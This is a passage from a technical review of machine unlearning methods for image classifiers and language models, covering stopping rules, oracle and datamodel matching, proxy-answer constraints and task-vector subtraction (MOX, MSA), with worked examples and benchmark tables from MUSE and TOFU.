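Both of these rules need suitable unseen data. *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents MU-Mis, which instead bases its stopping rule on the model's response to the forgotten pictures. It measures input sensitivity, which is how much the logits change when the pixels change slightly, and uses a ratio of these sensitivities to decide when to stop.

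The argument for this signal follows a picture's effect through training. Each update that uses the picture changes the learned function, and under several simplifications the model's final sensitivity to that picture splits into

$$\text{the picture's own contribution} + \text{the contribution of other pictures} + \text{the initial sensitivity}$$

If the last two parts are small, the sensitivity shows roughly how much the picture contributed to its own prediction. The initial sensitivity is small. In the paper's measurements, sensitivity to training pictures was around $10^{-4}$ before training and around $10^3$ after.

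That comparison does not show that a trained network is more sensitive to its training pictures than to unseen ones. Comparing logits gives more specific evidence. The paper found that a picture's contribution appears as greater sensitivity in the logit for its own class than in the other logits, and MU-Mis works by reducing this gap.

The weakest assumption is that other pictures contribute little to the sensitivity. In the paper's formula, an exact copy of a forgotten picture contributes as much as the picture itself. If the copy is in the retain set, the retrained model should stay sensitive to the picture, and a rule that stops only when the sensitivity falls would continue unlearning for too long. Sensitivity is therefore least reliable as a stopping signal when the forget and retain sets are entangled.

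Accuracy is simpler to monitor, and *Potion* (2024) adds a buffer to it as a margin for error. But accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. In the two-answer model, with the three forgotten cats all starting at a probability of 0.99, accuracy stays at 100% for about 1,025 steps and then drops to zero in one step, so a buffer of ten or twenty points makes no difference. Larger forget sets give a smoother curve because the top answers for their pictures change at different times, but the model can still lose a lot of confidence before accuracy falls.

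In FOM-UL, the criterion for having unlearned enough determines both how long the update runs and how many layers it changes. If the criterion requires too much forgetting, FOM-UL extends the update to lower-ranked layers, where the same amount of forgetting causes a larger loss of performance on retained data.

### MASC's violation rate

MASC, short for margin self-correction, is a newer method whose loss and stopping rule use the same measurement. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, compare each token of a forgotten answer with the $k$ most likely alternatives. If the token's logit is $z_y$ and the alternatives form the set $S$, the margin is

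$$m = \beta z_y - \log\sum_{v \in S} e^{\beta z_v}$$

where $\beta$ controls how much the strongest alternative dominates the comparison. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, the forgotten token has a logit of 5 and the two best alternatives have logits of 3 and 2. The margin is about 1.69, which means that the token has 84% of the probability shared by these three. If unlearning lowers its logit to 3, the margin becomes −0.31 and its share falls to 42%.

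The developer sets $\rho$, the largest acceptable share for a token. A token whose share exceeds $\rho$ is a violation, and an answer's violation rate is the fraction of its tokens that are violations. The forget loss lowers the share only of tokens that are above $\rho$ or just below it, while a KL term keeps the model close to its original outputs on retained data. Training stops when the average violation rate on a sample of 8 to 16 forgotten texts falls to a tolerance $\alpha$.

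This limits exact copying. If $\beta = 1$ and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of an answer's $T$ tokens are violations, the probability that the model reproduces the whole answer is at most $\rho^{(1-\alpha)T}$, with the exponent rounded up. For 50 tokens, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, this limit is $0.5^{40}$, or about one in a trillion.

The guarantee is narrower than it first appears. The rule uses an average, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ it would accept a sample of eight answers in which six have no violations and two have a violation rate of 80%. Di Gennaro and colleagues also acknowledge that the limit does not cover rewordings. In addition, $\rho$ is the same for a name and for the word "is", although a retrained model would still predict "is" with confidence. The tolerance allows some predictable words, but the developer has to guess how many to allow.

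Results on MUSE, a benchmark of BBC news articles and Harry Potter books, show how much depends on the data. These scores measure knowledge of the forgotten and retained texts:

| Model | News, forgotten | News, retained | Books, forgotten | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 54.9 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained | 32.6 | 55.3 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Descent-ascent | 25.3 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
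| NPO with a retain loss | 51.8 | 44.4 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| SimNPO | 45.8 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| MASC | 19.4 | 23.1 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

For the books, MASC stopped very close to the retrained model. For the news articles, it removed more than retraining would have and lost over half of the retained knowledge, the worst result in the table. In both cases it reduced word-for-word recall too far, to scores of about 1, compared with 20 for the model retrained without the news articles and 14 for the one retrained without the books.

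MASC took 65 seconds on the books, compared with 572 for descent-ascent and 2,648 for SimNPO. On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, it took 88 seconds, compared with 907 for descent-ascent and 542 for SimNPO. Early stopping may not explain the whole difference, because MASC trained only small LoRA matrices and the other methods ran with their own published settings. MASC's results also varied more between runs on TOFU. Its score for how far the answers differed from the forgotten ones had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with at most 0.03 for the other methods. This may be because such a small sample of texts makes the stopping time erratic.

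Di Gennaro and colleagues then measured the violation rate under other methods. It fell steadily under MASC but stayed near its starting value under descent-ascent and SimNPO when all three had processed the same number of forgotten tokens. The rule would not have stopped either method within that number of tokens, so it is not a general stopping rule.

According to the paper, the other methods were not designed to lower the violation rate. A model can forget an answer while this rate stays high. Suppose a ten-token answer starts with a probability of 0.9 on every token, and unlearning lowers two of these probabilities to 0.0005 and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.35 to about one in ten million, but with $\rho = 0.5$ the violation rate only falls from 100% to 80%. Making a few tokens very unlikely can be enough for a loss on the whole answer, whereas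 MASC has to lower the probability of most tokens.

### Picking the winner afterwards

Without a reliable rule for when to stop, researchers often run many settings, save many checkpoints and report the best. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show in *Ascent Fails to Forget* how this can make even plain gradient ascent look successful. In their example, they tried seven learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.05 and five durations from one to ten epochs on their smallest random forget set, which had ten CIFAR-10 pictures.

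Some of these runs seemed to succeed, but only the final KLoM scores showed which learning rate and stopping point to pick. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion".

Chance is one reason a useless setting can appear to work. If each of 35 useless settings had a 5% chance of scoring well by luck, at least one would do so 83% of the time. Averaging over many models reduces this risk, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that KLoM became stable only with more than 80. With 20 or 50 models, the original and retrained networks seemed very different even on retained data, where they should be nearly the same.

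Training more models does not solve the other problem. Ascent may pass close to the retrained model before it ruins performance, and a search that compares every point on the path with the retrained model will find the closest one. The good score is then accurate for that setting, but a developer without a retrained model could not have chosen it. Choosing by KLoM would require 100 retrained models, when the purpose of unlearning was to avoid training one.

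The same doubt applies to the TOFU comparisons in *Negative Preference Optimization*, because taking each method's best epoch favours methods that perform well only briefly during training. *Deep Unlearn* also tuned against retrained models, which makes it more convincing that plain gradient ascent failed there.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that researchers should fix the selection criterion before deployment, or at least choose settings without looking at the final score. They report every run instead of just the best one. They recommend checking whether the original and retrained models differ more on the forget set than on other data, because otherwise there is little to unlearn. They also recommend checking how much the result changes with a slightly different step size or stopping time.

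A fair test could also imitate deployment. Researchers would retrain models for a few practice forget sets and use those models to choose the learning rate and the stopping rule. They would then apply both unchanged to new forget sets, using retrained models only to score the outcome. The practice sets should resemble the new ones in size and kind. JensUn's settings for 20 TOFU authors did badly on ten, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments the type of forget set determined whether any setting worked. Researchers should include the search in the compute they report and the failed runs in their results.

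### When no stopping time works

Even with perfect information, no single stopping time can suit every example, as the three forgotten cats showed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues therefore say that each point would need its own stopping value.

Jang and colleagues apply their stopping rule to each passage separately, and MASC's loss works on each token, no longer pushing a token once it is safely below the limit. But the model's prediction for an example can still change after the example is left out of the updates, as Hayes and colleagues found with random strings.

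Sometimes the best stopping time is before the first step. In the one-weight model with identical examples, every step of descent-ascent moves away from the retrained model, so a rule that stops only after the forget loss rises will always stop too late.

Rewinding would choose the worst possible checkpoint if the forgotten pictures were practically identical to the unseen ones, because the last model would make the same errors on both. In the five-checkpoint example, the last model's error on unseen cats would be 72% instead of 24%, the same as its error on the forget set, so SCRUB+R would return the fifth checkpoint. Comparing the two errors within each checkpoint would not identify the right one either, because they would be equal throughout the run.

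## Replacing ascent with predicted outputs or subtracted updates

Developers need stopping rules because gradient ascent has no target. If they knew what a model retrained without the forget set would output for each forgotten example, they could train towards those outputs with ordinary gradient descent, and the training would settle there. They can also avoid ascent by training a copy of the model to memorise the forget set, then subtracting the resulting weight change from the original weights.

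### Copying a retrained model's outputs

Georgiev and colleagues call the first approach oracle matching. They take a retrained model's logits on the forget set and on a random sample of the retain set, and fine-tune the original model to minimise the squared difference:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{x} \lVert f_x(\theta) - f_x^{\text{oracle}} \rVert^2$$

Here $f_x(\theta)$ denotes the model's logits on example $x$. The gradient with respect to the logits is $2(f_x - f_x^{\text{oracle}})$, so it is proportional to their remaining distance from the oracle's logits. It vanishes when the two match and reverses if the model overshoots.

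The three forgotten cats show the difference from ascent. Suppose each step removes a tenth of the distance between the current gap in logits and the retrained model's gap:

| Forgotten picture | Start | After 20 steps | After 50 steps | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cat | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A cat half hidden by a sofa | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A hairless cat in a knitted costume | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

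Under ascent, no number of steps suited all three pictures. Here any number above about 50 does.

Georgiev and colleagues tested oracle matching on CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. It brought KLoM scores close to those of full retraining while using less than 5% of the compute. Training from scratch took more than 60% of the full training time to do as well on the forget set. A retain sample of about 4% of the training data, or 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, was enough to guide the outputs on most of the other retained images.

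Oracle matching rarely overshot in longer runs and was also less sensitive to its settings than SCRUB, which gave reasonable results only within a less than tenfold range of learning rates. Georgiev and colleagues tuned SCRUB and the other existing methods separately for each forget set, but could use nearly the same oracle matching settings for all of them.

The training has to include the forgotten examples. In the linear model with 400 weights and 100 data points, training to match the retrained model's outputs on only the 95 retained points made almost no progress, because less than 0.01% of the necessary change in the weights lay in directions that affect predictions on those points.

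For the same kind of model, the researchers proved that oracle matching with random batches approaches the retrained weights exponentially fast, while ordinary training on the retain set with random batches can't shrink the squared distance faster than $1/t^2$ after $t$ steps. At the retrained weights, every example's matching loss is zero, so no batch changes the weights, whereas training on the true labels still moves them in different directions depending on the batch. However, ordinary training was slightly faster when it used all the data at each step and a strong penalty on large weights.

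### Predicting the outputs without retraining

Oracle matching requires the retrained model it is meant to replace. Datamodel matching, the practical version, predicts that model's outputs from estimates of how much each training example affects each prediction.

To get the estimates, Georgiev and colleagues trained thousands of models on random halves of the data. For a given picture $x$, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the output on $x$ from which examples a model had trained on. The coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$. Removing the forget set should then change the output to

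$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in \text{forget set}} \beta_i(x)$$

For example, the half-hidden cat starts with a gap of 4.60 between its two logits. If training on it added 3.00 to this gap, and training on the other two forgotten cats added 0.50 and 0.25, subtracting all three leaves a predicted gap of 0.85. That corresponds to a probability of 0.70, the same as the retrained model's.

Datamodel matching fine-tunes the model on the predicted outputs, as in oracle matching, because correcting each output as the model produces it would require a separate set of estimates for every new input. The weights would also still hold the deleted data.

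It did nearly as well as oracle matching with real outputs, and better than all the existing fine-tuning methods in the comparison. Several of those methods left the model further from the retrained one overall than no unlearning at all. The main CIFAR-10 test used the 100 images with the highest scores on the first component of the influence matrix. Gradient ascent and descent-ascent failed on this type of forget set at every setting in Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' tests.

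Average accuracy on retained and validation images did not fall, but the outputs on a minority of images still differed from a retrained model's, especially in the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning undoes some of the original overfitting. A retrained model is unusually confident about the images it trained on, and fine-tuning on a small sample may weaken that confidence for retained images outside the sample.

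### The cost of the predictions

The compute figures for datamodel matching leave out the compute needed to produce the estimates, on the grounds that a developer produces them once and can then handle many requests. The main results used 20,000 models, each trained on half the data. If training on half the data takes half the compute, that equals 10,000 full retrainings.

Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of models from 1,000 to 40,000. More models kept improving the predictions for random subsets of the data, but the benefit for unlearning levelled off, and 1,000 were enough for unlearning to work well. Even 1,000 models take about as much compute as 500 retrainings, so a developer would save compute only after more than 500 separate deletion requests. The estimates might need recalibrating before then, because the researchers tested single requests and warn that many updates may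 change the model substantially.

TRAK estimates the effects with about a thousandth of the compute by using the gradients of trained models instead of a regression over thousands of them. Unlearning with its estimates was less accurate than with the regression estimates but still clearly better than with the earlier methods. However, even the most efficient estimation techniques need at least about as much compute as training the original model, so retraining is the better choice for a single request.

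Language models add another difficulty, because the method predicts every logit separately. A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs ten logits per image, but Llama 3 outputs roughly 128,000 per token, so a 200-token passage would need over 25 million predictions. Georgiev and colleagues tested only classifiers with few classes and say that larger outputs will require additional techniques.

### Proxy answers as a limit on forgetting

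Roughly predicting how a retrained language model would behave can take much less compute than retraining one. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* uses another language model to predict what a model without the deleted knowledge would answer. The prompt contains several example questions, each with the true answer and the answer of a model that never learned it. The prompted model then writes similar uninformed answers, called proxy answers, for the questions in the forget set.

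One TOFU question is about the genre of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The true answer is French literature. A model that was never trained on text about him answered "alternate history", and GPT-4o's proxy answer was "science fiction".

The proxy answer sets a limit on the loss. During unlearning, the method compares the current model's loss on the true answer with its loss on the proxy answer, and adds a penalty if the true answer has become less likely than the proxy:

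$$\text{penalty} = \mu \max\big(0,\; \ell(\text{true answer}) - \ell(\text{proxy answer})\big)$$

With losses of 3.0 and 2.0, the penalty is $\mu$, a weight the developer chooses. With losses of 1.0 and 2.0, the penalty is zero and forgetting continues.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the comparison in the formula above, applying a penalty while the true answer is still the more likely one. That penalty would apply from the start, because the model has memorised the true answers. In the run with two authors to forget, the penalty stayed at zero throughout, which fits the formula.

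Some evidence suggests that the limit is in the right place. Under the retrained model, the losses on the proxy answers were close to the losses on the true ones, and the match improved when a larger language model wrote the proxies. Unlearning was also fast, taking 288 seconds, compared with 267 for the ordinary version and 5,240 for retraining. Writing the proxy answers took about 15 seconds.

The full method, EGUP, combines the penalty with weights that reduce forgetting on examples resembling the retained data. These are its results on Llama-2-7B with ten TOFU authors to forget. Overlap compares the model's answers with the correct ones:

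| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| NPO with a retain loss | under 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| The same with EGUP | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Descent-ascent | under 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| The same with EGUP | under 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Adding EGUP to NPO greatly improved forgetting and helped preserve performance on the retained authors, although overlap on those authors was still well below the retrained model's. Adding it to descent-ascent made the overshooting slightly worse and further reduced performance on the retained authors.

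The limit may fail because it changes with the model during unlearning. The method measures the loss on the proxy answer with the current model, so if unlearning damages the model's language in general, both losses rise and the penalty can stay small. Forgetting 20 authors with plain gradient ascent left utility at zero with or without EGUP. On the BBC news articles in MUSE, adding EGUP to descent-ascent lowered the score for retained knowledge from 22 to 0, while adding it to NPO with a retain loss raised the score from 37 to 46. The retrained model scored 55.

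The prompt also needs sample answers from a model that never learned the facts. For TOFU, the model before fine-tuning can supply them. For facts learned in pretraining, the developer would have to find another model that doesn't know them.

### Subtracting what a copy learns

The other way to avoid ascent needs no predicted outputs. It comes from task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022 for editing models by adding and subtracting weights. As *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) explains, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set until the copy overfits. The difference between the copy's weights and the original ones is the task vector, which the developer subtracts from the original model:

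$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{copy}} - \theta)$$

For example, if two weights start at $(0.50, -0.20)$ and overfitting moves them to $(0.56, -0.30)$, the task vector is $(0.06, -0.10)$. With $\alpha = 2$, the unlearned weights are $(0.38, 0)$.

Sharp MinMax also overfits the forget set on purpose, but in a part of the network that the developer keeps. Here, the developer uses the overfitted copy only to find a direction. Training the copy is stable because its loss can't fall below zero. The subtraction is a single step of length set by $\alpha$. But the formula doesn't determine which $\alpha$ would match the retrained model, so the developer still faces the problem of when to stop.

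The task vector can also include changes to weights that other knowledge depends on. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that subtracting it can raise the loss on retained data. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), the method works in theory when the task to forget is unrelated to the retained tasks or contradicts them. This excludes many forget sets that are entangled with retained data.

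*Unmerge* (2026) starts with the whole change in weights from fine-tuning and learns which part to subtract, so that the rest behaves like a change learned from the retained data alone. It does this without training a separate copy of the model.

### MOX

MOX (model extrapolation) changes how the copy is trained. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the copy to memorise the forget set while a KL term keeps its outputs on retained data close to the original model's. They then apply the same subtraction formula.

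The KL term helps because a small change in the weights affects the outputs almost linearly, so the opposite change has roughly the opposite effect. If the copy's outputs on retained data have hardly changed, they should hardly change after the subtraction either. This becomes less reliable for long steps because the largest error in the linear approximation grows with $\alpha^2$, so it is 16 times as large at $\alpha = 4$ as at $\alpha = 1$.

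These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the MUSE news articles:

| Model | Word-for-word recall, forgotten articles | Knowledge, forgotten articles | Knowledge, retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Descent-ascent | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Plain task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 2$ | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
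| MOX, $\alpha = 4$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 8$ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

MOX protected the retained knowledge extremely well up to $\alpha = 4$, the paper's usual setting. But that setting removed far too much, leaving almost no knowledge of articles on which a retrained model still scores 33. An $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 would have been much closer to retraining. Trying several values is quick, since computing five versions from trained copies took under five seconds, but choosing between them still requires a target.

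Huang and colleagues argue that ascent is unstable because it reverses the training that produced the model, and that descent avoids this. They prove that descent on the forget set converges without collapse under some standard assumptions, but the proof concerns the copy that memorises the forget set, not the model that the subtraction produces. They also find that MOX moves the weights in nearly the same direction as NPO, so its advantage must come mostly from the retain term and the limited length of the step.

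The experiments only partly support the claim of stability. On MUSE, plain ascent and NPO destroyed the model's retained knowledge, but as the paper defines them, neither has a retain loss, while MOX does. On TOFU, every method, including plain ascent, kept Llama-2's utility between 0.63 and 0.66. MOX's forget quality there was 0.06 at $\alpha = 4$, just above the usual threshold, and 0.03 at $\alpha = 8$. These scores come from the last epoch instead of the best one, which helps the case for MOX.

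### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

If a model has already memorised the forget set, fine-tuning a copy on that set may reveal little about how the model learned it. In the linear example with one retained input, $(1,1,0)$, and one forgotten input, $(0,1,1)$, the original weights $(0.67, 1.33, 0.67)$ already fit both targets. Further training on the forgotten example therefore changes nothing, and the task vector is zero.

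In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tune a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set. If the checkpoint in the linear example has weights of zero, training it on the forgotten example changes them by $(0,1,1)$. Subtracting half of this change from the original weights gives $(0.67, 0.83, 0.17)$, which predicts 1 for the forgotten example, as the retrained model does. But the retained prediction falls from 2 to 1.5, because the two examples share the middle feature.

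The method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), can correct this by adding a second vector. Training the checkpoint on the retained example gives $(1,1,0)$. Subtracting two thirds of the forget vector and adding one third of the retain vector produces

$$(0.67, 1.33, 0.67) - \tfrac{2}{3}(0,1,1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1,1,0) = (1,1,0)$$

These are exactly the retrained weights, though without the retrained model a developer would have to find the two fractions by trial and error.

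Rezaei and colleagues tested MSA on Llama-3.1-8B with 20 TOFU authors to forget. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest in meaning to the true answer, to the retrained model's answer or to one of several wrong answers:

| Method | Forgotten authors: not closest to the true answer | Forgotten authors: closest to the retrained model's answer | Retained authors: knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
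| Original | 3% | 2% | 100% |
| Descent-ascent | 49% | 26% | 88% |
| NPO | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| Plain task vector | 80% | 27% | 51% |
| MSA, from the base model | 82% | 45% | 92% |

MSA caused about as much forgetting as the plain task vector, with far less damage. Its retain vector may explain part of the difference. On OLMo-2-7B, MSA's advantage was more forgetting, and both methods kept 82% of the retained knowledge when MSA used the latest checkpoint.

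MSA can also restore knowledge that false training data displaced. Llama-3.1-8B answered 44% of questions about well-known people and things correctly after training on false documents about them, compared with 65% for a model that had never seen the documents. MSA brought accuracy back to 64%, while the plain task vector left it at about 44% and descent-ascent lowered it to 26%.

The checkpoint doesn't have to be recent. The OLMo model had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before training on the TOFU authors. Unlearning with checkpoints from 2.2 trillion tokens onwards kept between 82% and 85% of the retained knowledge, compared with 64% for a checkpoint from 0.5 trillion. But the checkpoint should come from before the model first trained on the forget set, so a useful one may not exist for a text that appears in many copies throughout pretraining.

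### Subtraction in larger models

Subtraction is practical for much larger models than datamodel matching, since it needs only ordinary fine-tuning and some arithmetic on the weights. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied plain task vectors to models with up to 32 billion parameters. This table shows how much of the original accuracy each model lost on the knowledge it had to forget:

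| Model | Direct questions | Questions answered by ruling out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 32% |

Forgetting was narrow in all three models, regardless of size. They lost at most about half as much accuracy on questions that required eliminating the other possible answers as they did on direct questions. Much of the forgetting was also shallow, since rounding the weights to fewer bits restored 39% to 66% of the answers to direct questions that the models had seemed to forget. Qian and colleagues placed task vectors between the methods that caused the most forgetting but halved the model's reasoning score and those that preserved reasoning but caused little forgetting.
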